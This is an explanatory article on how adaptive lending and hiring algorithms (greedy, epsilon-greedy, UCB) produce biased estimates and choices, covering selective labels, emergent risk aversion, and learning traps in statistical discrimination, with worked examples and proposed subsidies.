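# Exploration-Induced Bias in Adaptive Lending and Hiring Algorithms

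## How lending and hiring systems learn from their own decisions

Many lenders and employers use software to sort applicants, and some of that software learns from the results of its own choices. For example, it approves a loan, records whether the borrower repays, and adjusts how it rates the next applicant. Exploration-induced bias is a skew in the system's choices caused by how it gathers data. The system collects many results about the kinds of people it favours and few or none about the rest, so a mistaken low rating can go uncorrected for years.

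Lending and hiring systems follow the same loop. A model gives each applicant a score, such as the estimated chance that a borrower repays or that an interview ends in a hire. The firm approves applicants above a cut-off, or as many as its money or its interviewers' time allows. It then waits perhaps weeks to learn how an interview went, or months or years to learn how a loan turned out. The firm adds the results to its data, fits the model again, and uses the new scores to decide who gets the next loan or interview. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) describes the decision part of this loop in five steps. The problem arises in the last step, because the firm sees an outcome only if the applicant's score reached the cut-off.

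Researchers call such data selectively labelled, where the "label" is the outcome that the model has to predict. A refused loan shows no repayment or default, and a rejected applicant shows no job performance. The term comes from *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017), which uses the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant returns for a hearing only if the judge released that defendant. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (2025), D'Amour describes meeting the problem as a consultant to a microlending company where loan officers had made all the past decisions. D'Amour could use repayment records to check a new model where it would have refused loans that the officers had made, but had no such records where it would have made loans that the officers had refused. Outcomes can be missing for most of the data. At the large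 American company studied in *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2020), recruiters rejected 95 percent of applicants at the first résumé review.

### Options, rewards and regret

The mathematical model of this situation is called a "multi-armed bandit", after a gambler who faces several slot machines (one-armed bandits) that look alike but pay differently. In the basic version, described in Slivkins's textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), a system has a fixed number of options. In each round it picks one and observes the reward for that option alone. An option, or "arm" in the technical literature, is a choice open to the system, such as approving a kind of loan or interviewing a kind of applicant. The reward is the measured result of that choice, and someone has to decide what to measure. A lender might use profit. Li and colleagues used whether an interview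 led to a hire, minus the cost of the interview, so their reward reflects the firm's judgment of a candidate, not how well that person later did the job.

Exploitation means choosing the option with the best record so far. Exploration means choosing another one in order to learn about it. The two compete for the same rounds, since a loan that a lender makes to learn something is a loan it does not make to the borrower who looks safest. Regret is the reward lost, compared with always choosing the best option:

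R(t) = t·m − (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₜ)

Here m is the true average reward of the best option, and m₁ to mₜ are the true average rewards of the options the system chose in rounds 1 to t. A lender cannot compute its regret in practice because it does not know the true averages. Theorists use regret to compare rules.

### Three rules at one small lender

A hypothetical lender has money for one loan per round. It can lend to an applicant with a long credit record (option A) or a short one (option B). The reward is 1 if the borrower repays and 0 if not. Unknown to the lender, 60 percent of A borrowers and 80 percent of B borrowers repay, so B is the better option. To make the comparison between rules fair, each rule faces the same preset outcomes. The first five A borrowers repay, default, repay, repay and default. The first three B borrowers default, repay and repay. Under every rule, the lender first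 tries each option once, so it starts with one success for A and one failure for B.

The greedy rule always picks the option with the highest average reward so far. It never explores on purpose.

Epsilon-greedy exploits with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks at random among all the options, the current leader included. With K options and no tie for the lead, this gives

- probability of choosing the leader: 1 − ε + ε/K
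- probability of choosing any one of the others: ε/K

With two options and ε = 0.2, the leader gets the loan with probability 0.9 and the other option with probability 0.1. Each figure is a choice probability, or propensity, which is the system's probability of making a given choice at the time of the decision. Setting ε to zero gives the greedy rule. Haupt and Narayanan (2022), in *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, study a common version in which ε shrinks towards zero slowly enough that exploration never stops.

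The third rule is the upper confidence bound, or UCB, and its principle is optimism. It scores each option by its average reward plus a bonus that is larger when there is less data about the option, and picks the highest score:

score = average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the number of the round, ln is the natural logarithm and n is how many times the system has chosen that option. In the table, the figures in brackets are the UCB scores for A and B just before the choice. For epsilon-greedy, suppose that the random draw calls for exploration in round 5 and lands on B.

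| Round | Greedy | Epsilon-greedy | UCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A repays | A repays | A repays |
| 2 | B defaults | B defaults | B defaults |
| 3 | A defaults | A defaults | A defaults (2.48, 1.48) |
| 4 | A repays | A repays | A repays (1.68, 1.67) |
| 5 | A repays | B repays | B repays (1.70, 1.79) |
| 6 | A defaults | A repays | B repays (1.76, 1.84) |
| Averages after round 6 | A 0.60, B 0 | A 0.75, B 0.50 | A 0.67, B 0.67 |
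| Regret after round 6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The greedy lender will never make another B loan. A has one repayment on record, so its average always stays above zero, while B's average stays at zero because the lender collects no new data on B. By round 6 the lender's estimate for A is exactly right, but its estimate for B is 80 percentage points too low. Each further round adds 0.2 to the regret, which makes about 200 lost repayments in 1,000 rounds. The probability that the first A borrower repays and the first B borrower defaults is 0.6 × 0.2, or 12 percent. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, give the same trap as the classic example of why greedy rules fail. Such failures still occur with substantial probability when the rule starts with many samples, according to results reviewed in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026).

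Under epsilon-greedy, the lender returns to B only by chance. While A leads, B has a one in ten chance of a loan in each round, so the average wait is ten rounds. The probability of at least one B loan in rounds 3 to 5 was only 27 percent. After that loan, the lender goes straight back to A because A's estimate of 0.67 is higher than B's 0.50, and the rule doesn't account for how little data B's estimate is based on.

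UCB reaches round 6 with the same history and picks B. The system has made two B loans and three A loans, so it has less evidence about B, and B's larger bonus gives it the higher score. UCB chose B in round 5 because B's bonus had grown in every round without a B loan until it outweighed A's better record, so neither choice was random. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* explains that an option scores high because it has performed well or because the system has rarely tried it, and that both are reasons to choose it. If the option turns out to be worse than its score suggested, the new data shrink the bonus and the score falls.

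Over long runs the differences widen. If a greedy lender has settled on the wrong option, a hundred times as many rounds bring a hundred times the regret. The textbook proves upper bounds on regret that grow roughly as the two-thirds power of the number of rounds for epsilon-greedy with a suitably shrinking ε, and roughly as the square root for UCB. A hundredfold increase in rounds therefore multiplies these bounds by about 22 and 10, ignoring slower-growing factors. A fixed ε is worse than a shrinking one because the lender keeps making a set share of loans at random after it has learned everything it needs. Thompson sampling, which *A survey on multi-player bandits* (2022) lists with these among the common algorithms, explores by randomly drawing an average for each option that is plausible given the data so far, then choosing the option with the highest draw.

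### Frozen, retrained and exploring systems

Lenders and employers rarely describe their software in these terms, but the kind of system they use matters a good deal.

A frozen model learns once from historical data and does not change as it scores applicants. Li and colleagues describe this approach as common among firms. A frozen model can be badly wrong about some applicants, but its errors do not compound, because it receives no new results. If the firm later replaces it with a model that learns from the loans the old one approved, the firm is still running a feedback loop, with rounds that last for years.

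Each time a model is retrained, it learns from the outcomes of its own approvals. The firm is in effect following a greedy rule, picking the applicants with the best predictions and learning about other people only by accident. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, trace the greedy strategy to ordinary statistical learning, where the data are given and the only task is to generalise from them. The strategy transfers poorly to settings where decisions determine which data exist. According to its *2025 Annual Report*, the American online lending company Upstart updates its model throughout the year, and its training data passed 100 million repayment events at the end of 2025. Upstart roughly fits this pattern, but it has also added loans made elsewhere, which is one of several ways to learn about borrowers whom a lender did not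 approve.

A toy population that Valdrighi and colleagues use in a proof shows how far retraining can go wrong. Everybody in it repays. Nine applicants in ten have the value −1 on some feature, and one in ten has +1. The model multiplies this value by a single adjustable number, anywhere from zero to some maximum, and approves any score of zero or more. With everyone's outcomes to learn from, the best setting is zero, which approves everyone. But a model that starts at any setting above zero approves only the +1 applicants. They all repay, so retraining on them pushes the number to its maximum, and the other nine-tenths get the lowest score the model can give. More retraining changes nothing. The example is contrived, and its model is much cruder than any real scorecard, but it contains no false records and no change in how people behave. In *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine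 learning*, Kilbertus (2021) similarly concluded that the data produced by fixed cut-offs in general are not enough to improve either the model or the decisions, and proposed putting some randomness into who gets approved.

Retraining does not always fail, though. A credit model estimates how details such as income and debts relate to repayment across all applicants, so the outcome of one loan also helps it predict others. Slivkins and colleagues proved that a greedy rule can succeed when it uses such details, provided that applicants are varied enough and the details relate to reward in a simple form, such as a weighted sum. In most of the other settings they examined, greedy rules usually fail. The theorem does not establish whether a given lender's applicants are varied enough, which has to be checked in that lender's data.

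The third kind of system explores on purpose, giving some loans or interviews to people it would otherwise reject so that the results can improve its later predictions. Li and colleagues built a résumé screener that does this with a form of UCB, which adds a bonus to the scores of applicants who differ from those already in the data. *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (Lee, Padh and colleagues, 2026) simulates a lender that each quarter grants loans to a sample of applicants from a band between clear acceptance and clear rejection.

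Hiring systems that explore seem to be rare. As far as Li and colleagues know, most commercial hiring software learns from past examples without exploring, and they found no firm using a bandit method in their review of industry surveys. Vendors keep their algorithms secret, so this is weak evidence that no such systems exist. Still, it suggests that theorems about the greedy rule fit current hiring practice better than theorems about epsilon-greedy or UCB.

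### Three meanings of "bias"

Statisticians call an estimate biased if it is wrong on average. If a thousand identical lenders ran the same rule and their estimates for option B averaged 70 percent when the true figure was 80, the estimate would be biased. A second meaning concerns choices rather than estimates: a rule is biased if it favours one of several equally good options. Haupt and Narayanan call a rule risk-neutral if, in the long run, it chooses equally often among options with the same average reward. They proved that epsilon-greedy can violate this condition by coming to choose the option with steadier rewards more often. The third meaning, the everyday and legal one, is unequal treatment of social groups.

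None of these implies the others. Haupt and Narayanan separate the first two with variants of epsilon-greedy that give extra weight to results from choices the rule was unlikely to make. One variant splits its choices evenly between two equally good options, at least when one of them has a fixed reward, but its estimates are still wrong on average. When they increased the weights until the estimates were right on average, the rule in their simulations tilted the other way, choosing the option with the more variable reward more often.

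Unequal treatment of groups is also a separate problem. A model that underrates every applicant by the same five points has biased estimates but still ranks everybody correctly. A lender might drift towards three-year loans over equally profitable five-year ones without affecting one group more than another, if all groups ask for both in the same proportions. A lender with accurate estimates and no tilt in its approvals can still charge one group a higher interest rate.

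Haupt and Narayanan argue that an algorithm's preference for steady rewards could lead a lender to refuse minority applicants who are as likely to repay as the people it approves, because unequal access to credit has made minority credit histories more variable. The algorithm's bias toward steady rewards would cause this bias against minority applicants only if their credit histories are in fact more variable, which needs separate evidence.

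## Why epsilon-greedy comes to prefer options with steadier outcomes

Epsilon-greedy compares options by their average recorded rewards, and its own choices determine how many rewards go into each average. It keeps choosing an option after good results but mostly stops after bad ones, so an average that starts too low takes longer to correct than one that starts too high. This effect is stronger for options whose rewards vary a lot and does not occur for an option that always gives the same reward.

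### Recorded averages tend to be too low

Suppose a lender chooses between two kinds of loan, A and B, and half the borrowers of each kind repay. The lender makes one loan of each kind, then makes a third loan of whichever kind has the better record, tossing a coin if they are tied. The first two loans have four equally likely outcomes.

| First A loan | First B loan | Third loan | Expected average for A after round 3 |
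|---|---|---|---|
| repaid | repaid | A or B, by coin toss | 0.875 |
| repaid | default | A | 0.75 |
| default | repaid | B | 0 |
| default | default | A or B, by coin toss | 0.125 |

In the second row, A has one repayment on record and gets another loan, which adds half a repayment on average, so its expected average is 1.5 / 2 = 0.75. In the first row, A's average stays at 1 if the coin toss selects B and drops to an expected 0.75 if it selects A, so its expected average is 0.875. The mean of the four rows is 0.4375, below the true repayment rate of 0.5. By symmetry, B's expected average is also 0.4375.

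The shortfall arises even though every record in this example is correct. Among 1,000 such lenders, about 500 make a second A loan, and the repayment rates they record for A average 62.5 percent. The other 500 stop after one A loan, in most cases because it defaulted, and their rates average 25 percent. The mean over all lenders is therefore 43.75 percent. Pooling all 1,500 A loans would give a repayment rate of 50 percent, because lenders with good first results contribute more loans to the pool. But a single lender has only its own record of A loans, which may consist of one default.

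Nie, Tian and colleagues (2018) proved in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that, under any rule that meets two conditions, every option's expected recorded average in any round fixed in advance is at or below its true average. The first condition is that if the rule picks an option when its recorded average is low, it would also pick that option if the average were higher and everything else were the same. The second is that if the rule passes over an option, that option's results don't affect which of the others it picks. The expected recorded average equals the true average only if the number of times the rule picks an option does not depend on that option's own results. The greedy rule, epsilon-greedy, UCB and Thompson sampling all meet both conditions.

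For a three-round greedy rule like the one above, but with ties going to A, they give the exact bias of A's average as

bias = −½ · a(1 − a) · b

where a and b are the true success rates of A and B. With both rates at one half the bias is −1/16, the same shortfall as in the table.

The bias can be large in short runs. In one simulation, Nie and colleagues used two options with true average rewards of 1.0 and 0.75, each with a standard deviation of 1. With ε = 0.1, epsilon-greedy's recorded averages had a bias of −0.25 after both 8 and 16 rounds, as large as the true difference between the options. Over long runs, the bias depends on whether the rule keeps exploring. They found that the bias under epsilon-greedy was essentially zero after many rounds, while the greedy rule still had a bias of −0.2 after 1,000 rounds because it never returned to the options it had dropped.

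Recorded averages can also be too high. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, called the earlier paper misleading for practitioners because its theorem covers only an option and a round chosen in advance. In practice, a firm may stop a trial when the results look good, or look up the average of whichever option won. Both habits push the average upward. If a lender tests a new kind of loan with a true repayment rate of 80 percent, stops at the first repayment and reports the share repaid, their formula gives an expected report of 89 percent. Picking the winner has a similar effect in the three-round example, where the higher of the two recorded averages after round 3 has an expected value of 0.6875, even though each average taken separately has an expected value of 0.4375.

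Shin and colleagues also derived a formula that explains the direction of the bias for any given option:

bias = − Cov(recorded average, number of times chosen) / expected number of times chosen

The covariance (Cov) is positive, and the bias negative, when high averages go together with many choices, as they usually do when a rule favours options that have done well. If a trial stops early because of good results, high averages go together with few choices, and the bias is positive. When sampling, stopping and picking the winner all depend on the data, the net bias can go either way. It is provably always upward for the option reported by the lil' UCB algorithm, which stops when it has tried one option much more often than the rest. A vendor that runs a trial and quotes the winner's average may therefore be overstating that option's true average, while the same system underestimates the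 options it passed over. The downward bias is the one that matters for what epsilon-greedy picks next, because the rule compares all its options in every round and has no stopping point.

### More variable rewards mean a larger error

In 2001, Denrell and March described how learners underrate options they have stopped trying, which they called the "hot stove effect". Psychologists have since used it to explain why people seem to avoid risk and why they underestimate how trustworthy others are. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) extended the theory to learners who try an option less often without dropping it. For example, a firm that prefers graduates of university A may hire a few from university B when too few A graduates accept its offers, so it keeps learning about B, but slowly.

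In Denrell's simplest model, a learner collects k results from an option whose true average is zero. If their average is above zero, the learner collects h more results, and otherwise only l more. For normally distributed rewards with standard deviation σ, the final average has the expected value

−σ · √k · (h − l) / (√(2π) · (k + l) · (k + h))

Suppose the learner sees two results at first, then ten more after a good start but only one more after a bad start. The bias is then −0.14 when σ, the spread of the rewards, is 1, and −0.71 when σ is 5. Ten further results pull a good first average of +1 down to 1/6 on average, whereas one further result only brings a bad first average of −1 up to −2/3. A larger σ makes the first averages more extreme in both directions, and because the later results correct the good ones much more than the bad ones, the bias grows in proportion to σ.

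Taking the amount of data into account does not fully avoid the problem. Denrell studied Bayesian learners, which start with a correct picture of how good such options are in general and move away from it only as far as the data justify. If such a learner collects more data after good results, more than half of its estimates end up below the general average, at least when rewards and true averages follow normal distributions. Its estimates are still right on average over all the options it might meet, because the remaining ones are far enough above the general average to make up the difference.

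### Haupt and Narayanan's theorem

When two options are equally good, epsilon-greedy's preference for the one with steadier rewards persists even though its recorded averages eventually become accurate. Whenever it is not exploring, the rule chooses the option with the higher recorded average, however small the lead, and between equally good options that lead comes entirely from the remaining errors.

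Haupt and Narayanan published a theorem about this in *Games and Economic Behavior* in 2024. *Algorithmic Risk Aversion and Recommendation-Mediated Demand* (Haupt and Narayanan, January 2026) is a new version that keeps the theorem and moves the main application from lending to online platforms. They call the result emergent risk aversion, meaning a preference for steadier rewards that nobody programmed. They call a rule risk-averse if, among options with the same average reward, it chooses the less risky one more often in the long run. It is perfectly risk-averse if the probability of choosing the least risky of the best options goes to one. One option is less risky than another if anyone who likes more money and dislikes risk would prefer it.

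The theorem states that epsilon-greedy is perfectly risk-averse under these conditions:

- ε shrinks towards zero, but slowly enough that the sum of its values over all rounds is infinite. For example, ε = 1/t in round t is slow enough, but ε = 1/t² is not.
- One option pays a fixed amount, and no other option has a higher average.
- The rewards of every other option are spread continuously and symmetrically around their average. Rewards of +1 or −1 with equal probability also qualify.

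The formal statement also requires the fixed amount to be zero, but the result still holds for any fixed amount, because adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change what the rule does. The condition on ε is standard. If ε shrank too fast, the rule might never identify the best option.

The proof is easiest to follow with two options, a safe one that always yields a reward of 0 and a risky one that yields +1 or −1 with equal probability.

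1. Worse options drop out. The rule never stops exploring, so its averages become accurate, and it picks options with lower true averages less and less often. What remains is a comparison between the certain option and each risky option with the same average.
2. A single number decides which option leads. The certain option's average is always 0, so the risky option is ahead exactly when the total of its rewards so far is above zero. Haupt and Narayanan call the path of this total the advantage walk.
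3. The total moves only when the rule picks the risky option. This happens with probability 1 − ε/2 when the total is above zero and ε/2 when it is below. (At exactly zero the options are tied and the probability is one half.) At ε = 0.1, the rule tries the risky option in 95 percent of rounds when its total is above zero and in 5 percent when it is below.
4. The total crosses zero less and less often. Exploration never stops, so the total keeps spreading out, and the time since its last crossing tends to grow without limit.
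5. A total that has been above zero for a long time must have survived many moves without falling below. The probability that a symmetric random walk stays positive for n moves is about 1/√(πn), which goes to zero as n grows.

The third step causes the preference for steadier options. When the risky option is below zero, the algorithm tries it only once every 20 rounds on average, and each try has only an even chance of a good result. Good and bad runs are equally likely, but bad runs last longer because the same sequence of wins and losses takes 19 times as long to play out below zero as above it.

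The fifth step is incomplete as Haupt and Narayanan present it. Their bound uses only the probability of staying above zero, which would wrongly imply that the risky option's lead also vanishes with a constant ε. The total is also unlikely to stay below zero for long, so the proof has to compare the two probabilities. The total moves in almost every round when it is above zero but far less often when it is below, so it has far fewer chances to cross from below. This difference keeps growing only if ε keeps shrinking.

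The conclusion still holds, and for ε = 1/t, adding up probabilities shows this. Once the risky option is behind, it can take the lead in round s only if exploration selects it, which happens with probability 1/(2s). The probability that it then stays ahead until round t is of order 1/√(t − s). Multiplying these two probabilities and summing over all earlier rounds s gives a total of order ln t / √t, which goes to zero as t grows.

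### The size of the tilt when ε is fixed

A firm may well keep ε constant, for example by setting aside a tenth of its decisions for exploration, but the theorem does not cover this case. The calculation here, which is not in Haupt and Narayanan's work, uses results about random walks to estimate how strong the bias toward steadier options is when ε is constant.

Suppose that τ rounds have passed since the total last crossed zero. If it has been above zero, it has made about (1 − ε/2)τ moves, and if below, about (ε/2)τ. The probability of staying on one side falls with the square root of the number of moves. Comparing the two probabilities gives

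share of rounds with the risky option ahead ≈ √(ε/2) / (√(ε/2) + √(1 − ε/2))

At ε = 0.1 this is 0.224 / (0.224 + 0.975), or about 19 percent. A risk-neutral rule would give 50 percent.

This formula has a more rigorous basis. *Oscillating Brownian Motion* (Keilson and Wellner, 1978) studies a walk that moves up or down by one every round while it is at or above zero but often stands still while it is below. The paper proves that over long periods the walk behaves like a continuous random path whose variability changes each time it crosses zero. A formula in *On occupation times of one-dimensional diffusions* (Salminen and Stenlund, 2019) implies that the probability of such a path being above zero at any given time is σ₋ / (σ₊ + σ₋), where σ₊ and σ₋ are the standard deviations of its movement per unit of time above and below zero. The risky option's total has σ₊ = √(1 − ε/2) and σ₋ = √(ε/2),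 which gives the same formula as before, as an approximation for long runs.

The rule also chooses the risky option in some rounds while it is behind, which brings the option's share of all rounds to √((ε/2)(1 − ε/2)).

| ε | Risky option ahead, mean over runs | Risky option chosen, mean over runs | Risky option ahead, median run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 25% | 30% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 19% | 22% | 5% |
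| 0.05 | 14% | 16% | 2.5% |
| 0.01 | 7% | 7% | 0.5% |

The preference for the steadier option grows stronger as the rule explores less. A lender that cuts exploration from 10 percent of rounds to 1 percent to save money reduces the risky option's share of loans from 22 percent to 7 percent, although the two options are equally profitable. For small ε the share is close to √(ε/2), so it goes to zero as ε does, consistent with the theorem. A purely greedy rule also stops choosing the risky option, but for a simpler reason. A fair walk is certain to fall below zero eventually, and the greedy rule then never tries the risky option again.

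The last column of the table shows how misleading the mean can be. Lejay and Pigato (2017), in *Statistical estimation of the Oscillating Brownian Motion*, describe how the time above zero varies between runs and note that many paths spend most of their time on one side. Their formula implies that the median share of time above zero is ε/2. Among many lenders using ε = 0.1, half would have the risky option ahead in fewer than 5 percent of rounds, but about one in seven would have it ahead in more than half. A single lender's log could therefore show a strong preference for the risky option even though the rule tends to avoid it.

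These figures do not depend on how much the risky option's payoffs vary, as long as its average equals that of the certain option. If it paid +10 or −10, its total would be ten times as large but would be above and below zero in the same rounds, so it would lose to the certain option just as often. The amount of variation does matter when the rule compares two variable options, or when the risky option has a slightly higher average than the certain one.

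### Simulations outside the theorem's conditions

Haupt and Narayanan ran simulations to test how much the conditions matter, using ε = 1/t and 100 independent runs for each case. In a case that meets the conditions, the three options gave a fixed reward of 0, a random reward between −0.5 and 0.5, and a random reward between −1 and 1. The rule quickly settled on the fixed reward. The same happened when the average rewards were not zero, with a fixed reward of 0.5 against a random reward between −1 and 2.

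One simulation dropped the symmetry requirement and drew the risky rewards from an exponential distribution, in which most values are small and a few are very large. The certain option always gave 10, and the rule again chose it most of the time. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Haupt and Narayanan describe the distribution as having "rate 10". In standard usage that means an average of 0.1, and any sensible rule would prefer a certain 10. According to the caption, the two options have the same expectation, so they may have meant an average of 10, which would make the test fair. They also describe the result inconsistently, as perfect risk aversion in one passage and as a weaker form in another.

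In another simulation, none of the best options had a certain payoff. Three options paid random amounts within 0.25, 0.5 and 1 of an average of zero, and a fourth always paid −1. The rule chose the steadiest of the three most often, then the middle one, then the most variable one, with clear differences between them. Its risk aversion was not perfect, because it still chose the more variable options some of the time. This case is closer to most lending and hiring decisions than the theorem is, since a firm choosing between two applicants usually can't be certain how either will turn out.

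In one simulation, the options were not equally good. The certain option always gave a reward of 0, the risky one gave a random reward between −1 and 1.2, and a third always gave −1. The risky option was the best, with an average reward of 0.1, but after 1,000 rounds the rule was still choosing the certain option more than half the time. The earlier version by Haupt and Narayanan also reports this result. Epsilon-greedy with this kind of ε finds the best option in the long run, so the rule must eventually switch to the risky one. They conclude that a lender's decisions could stay discriminatory for a long time even if minority applicants were more likely to repay.

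How long the algorithm keeps avoiding the risky option depends heavily on ε = 1/t, which allows very little exploration. The first 1,000 rounds include an average of about 7.5 exploratory ones, or 2.5 for each of the three options. If the risky option has fallen behind, it gets about one more exploratory try on average each time the number of rounds grows twentyfold, but it would take about 160 results to put its average two standard errors above zero. A lender that kept ε at 0.1 would make about 100 exploratory choices in the same 1,000 rounds and would usually correct the mistake much sooner. Also, with only 100 runs, a share near one half is uncertain by about eight percentage points in either direction.

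### The lending example

In Haupt and Narayanan's lending example, the algorithm refuses minority applicants because their credit histories are more variable. As evidence, they quote the legal scholar Mehrsa Baradaran on how white suburbs and black inner cities in the United States came to have separate credit markets. The quotation supports the claim that access to credit was unequal. Whether epsilon-greedy would refuse minority applicants as a result depends on what the options and rewards are.

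The theorem fits one part of the example well. A lender can always refuse an application and earn exactly zero, so refusal is a certain option and approval is a risky one. Suppose a lender earns 100 dollars if a 1,000-dollar loan is repaid and loses 900 if it is not, and 90 percent of a certain kind of applicant repay. The expected profit is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 900 = 0, so these loans break even. If the lender learns by epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1, the calculation above suggests it will end up approving about 22 percent of these applicants. With a shrinking ε, it will stop approving them almost entirely.

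The rewards in this example are lopsided, with many small gains and a few large losses, so neither the theorem nor Keilson and Wellner's proof strictly covers them. The imbalance affects the first few rounds, since most records begin with a run of small gains. Over long periods, the size of any one gain or loss should matter less, because the total sums many of them.

Refused applicants lose something, but the lender loses no money by refusing break-even loans, so it has no financial reason to notice the tilt toward refusal. The tilt also affects slightly profitable loans. If the lender earned 110 dollars on a repaid loan and lost 890 on a default, the expected profit would be 10 dollars and the standard deviation 300. The lender would need to make about 3,600 such loans before their average recorded profit was likely to be two standard errors above zero. Until then, a few early defaults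 could make these loans look worse than refusal, and the lender would then approve them only when it explored. Loans that are clearly profitable or clearly unprofitable are much less affected.

This explains why a lender might refuse too many people near its cut-off, but it does not yet explain why it would refuse more people from one group. If two groups repay at the same rate and take out the same loans, the results of lending to them have the same average and also the same spread. With only two possible results, the repayment rate p settles both:

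standard deviation = (gain + loss) × √(p(1 − p))

For the break-even loans, the standard deviation is 1,000 × √(0.9 × 0.1) = 300 dollars in both groups, so epsilon-greedy has no steadier group to prefer. Haupt and Narayanan's example assumes applicants with similar chances of repaying but different variability in repayment, which is impossible for equal loans that are either repaid or not.

Varied credit histories do not change this. Suppose everyone in one group has a 90 percent chance of repaying, while in the other group half are certain to repay and half have an 80 percent chance. The second group's credit files would look more varied, but a borrower picked at random from either group has a 90 percent chance of repaying, so the rewards have the same distribution. A mixed group may well be harder for a credit model to score accurately, which is a real disadvantage, but it has a different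 cause from the one in the theorem.

A difference between groups would need some further cause, such as a difference in loan size. Suppose 90 percent of borrowers in each group repay, but one group borrows 1,000 dollars at a time and the other 5,000. The lender earns 110 dollars or loses 890 on each small loan, and earns 510 or loses 4,490 on each large one. The expected profit is 10 dollars in both cases, but the standard deviation is 300 dollars for the small loans and 1,500 for the large ones. If the lender has money for only one loan per round and ranks the groups by average profit per loan, it will tend to favour the group with small loans. If it instead compares each group with refusal, it will need about 90,000 large loans to establish that they are profitable, but only about 3,600 small ones. The difference would disappear if the lender recorded only whether each loan was repaid.

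In hiring, the noise could come from the way a firm measures performance, even if the workers themselves do not differ. If the reward is whether an interview leads to a hire, as in Li and colleagues' study, it is binary, so equal success rates again mean equal variation. But a firm might use supervisors' ratings, which could be less consistent for one group, for instance because its members work under many different managers. Two groups could then have the same average rating but different spreads. By Denrell's formula, ratings with twice the standard deviation would produce twice the downward bias in the early rounds. The 2026 version of Haupt and Narayanan's paper has a similar case, in which a platform recommends its own products more often because it measures customers' response to them more accurately, even if the products themselves do not differ from others.

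A difference in group size alone could also produce a gap. Recorded averages are least reliable when they are based on few results, and a small group takes longer to get past that stage. If a tenth of a lender's applicants come from one group, that group needs nine times as long as the rest to build up the same number of results, even if the lender approves both at the same rate. The problem is worse if ε shrinks as the lender's total number of decisions grows. With ε = 1/t, where t counts those decisions, half of the exploration expected in the first 1,000 decisions falls within the first 24, and only two or three of those applicants would come from the smaller group.

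Haupt and Narayanan give no data on whether loan profits or performance ratings actually vary more for minority applicants.

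## How an equally able group can stop being hired

Epsilon-greedy favors steady rewards, which can harm a group only if the group's results vary more than other people's. But employers can also stop hiring from a group that has the same distribution of ability as everyone else. Economists and computer scientists have built several models of how this happens. In most of them, an employer learns about a group only by hiring from it.

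### Firms that never explore

Komiyama and Noda (2020), in *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning*, treat a labour market as a bandit problem in which no firm explores on purpose. Komiyama and Noda published the paper in *Management Science* in 2024. Firms take turns to hire one worker each. A firm sees each candidate's characteristics x, such as exam scores or references, but discovers a worker's skill only after hiring, when it shares the result with all later firms. Skill depends on the characteristics as follows:

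skill = x·θ + random error

The number θ measures how strongly the characteristics relate to skill. It is the same for both groups, but firms don't know that. They estimate it separately for each group from past hires, because the same reference letter may mean different things for different groups. Each firm then hires the candidate with the highest predicted skill, which is called the greedy rule.

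Perpetual underestimation means that no firm ever hires from the group again after an initial sample of hires. The number of rival candidates matters a great deal. In Komiyama and Noda's simulations, candidates' characteristics average 3 with a standard deviation of 2. Suppose the true θ is 1 and firms have estimated it correctly for the majority, but a few disappointing hires have led them to estimate 0.2 for the minority. An average minority candidate then has a predicted skill of 0.6 instead of 3. Against one majority candidate, this person gets the job about one time in nine, because the rival sometimes has very weak characteristics. Against ten, all the rivals must be that weak, which happens about once in 2.5 billion rounds. Even a minority candidate two standard deviations above the average would beat ten rivals only about once in 5.5 million rounds.

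Komiyama and Noda proved a theorem for each case. If one candidate from each group applies in every round, expected regret after N hires is at most C·√N, ignoring slowly growing factors, so the average loss per hire goes to zero. The constant C depends on how much candidates differ. If the standard deviation fell from 2 to 1, one factor alone would raise the bound about fiftyfold, because firms would rarely meet a majority candidate weak enough to lose to the minority candidate.

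The second theorem covers one minority candidate per round against more than log₂ N majority candidates. The probability of perpetual underestimation then hardly falls as N grows, and expected regret is at least

C·(N − N₀) / K

where C is now a lower bound on that probability, N₀ is the number of initial hires and K is the number of candidates per round. Regret therefore grows almost in proportion to the number of hires. Komiyama and Noda describe the imbalance needed as small, but for 1,000 hires it is ten to one, and for a million it is twenty to one.

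The theorem's condition is sufficient, but the trap also appears when the majority outnumbers the minority by less than the theorem requires. A simulation of 1,000 hires, repeated 4,000 times, had two minority candidates per round and 2, 10, 30 or 100 majority candidates. Perpetual underestimation was rare when the groups were equal in number and became more frequent as the majority grew. The majority's initial sample also grew with its share of candidates, so the simulation does not fully separate the effect of more rivals from the effect of better data about them.

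The survey *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) groups the model with others that have a "learning trap", in which society learns little about a disfavoured group. The trap also hurts the firms because they keep missing the best candidate, so Komiyama and Noda recommend paying firms to explore.

### Subsidies and the Rooney Rule

Their first proposal is a subsidy equal to the UCB bonus. A firm that maximises predicted skill plus subsidy then hires as UCB would, trying candidates from the group it knows least about. The bounds on regret and total subsidy both grow roughly as √N, so the government never stops paying.

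A second version, the hybrid mechanism, stops the subsidy for a candidate once the bonus is smaller than the normal spread of predicted skill within the group. By then, some minority candidates look good enough for firms to hire them without a subsidy. The bound on regret still grows as √N, but the bound on the total subsidy hardly grows. In the simulations, perpetual underestimation never occurred under this mechanism. In the cheapest form of the mechanism, the government pays only the difference in predicted skill between the firm's favourite and the candidate the government wants it to hire, and the total subsidy stopped rising after about 100 hires. That form is hard to use because the government would need to know about the candidates firms rejected.

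A simpler plan would be to start with a larger sample and then leave firms alone. With ten majority and two minority candidates per round, this required at least 50 initial hires, about eight of them from the minority. Even an initial sample of 20 cost more than the hybrid subsidy.

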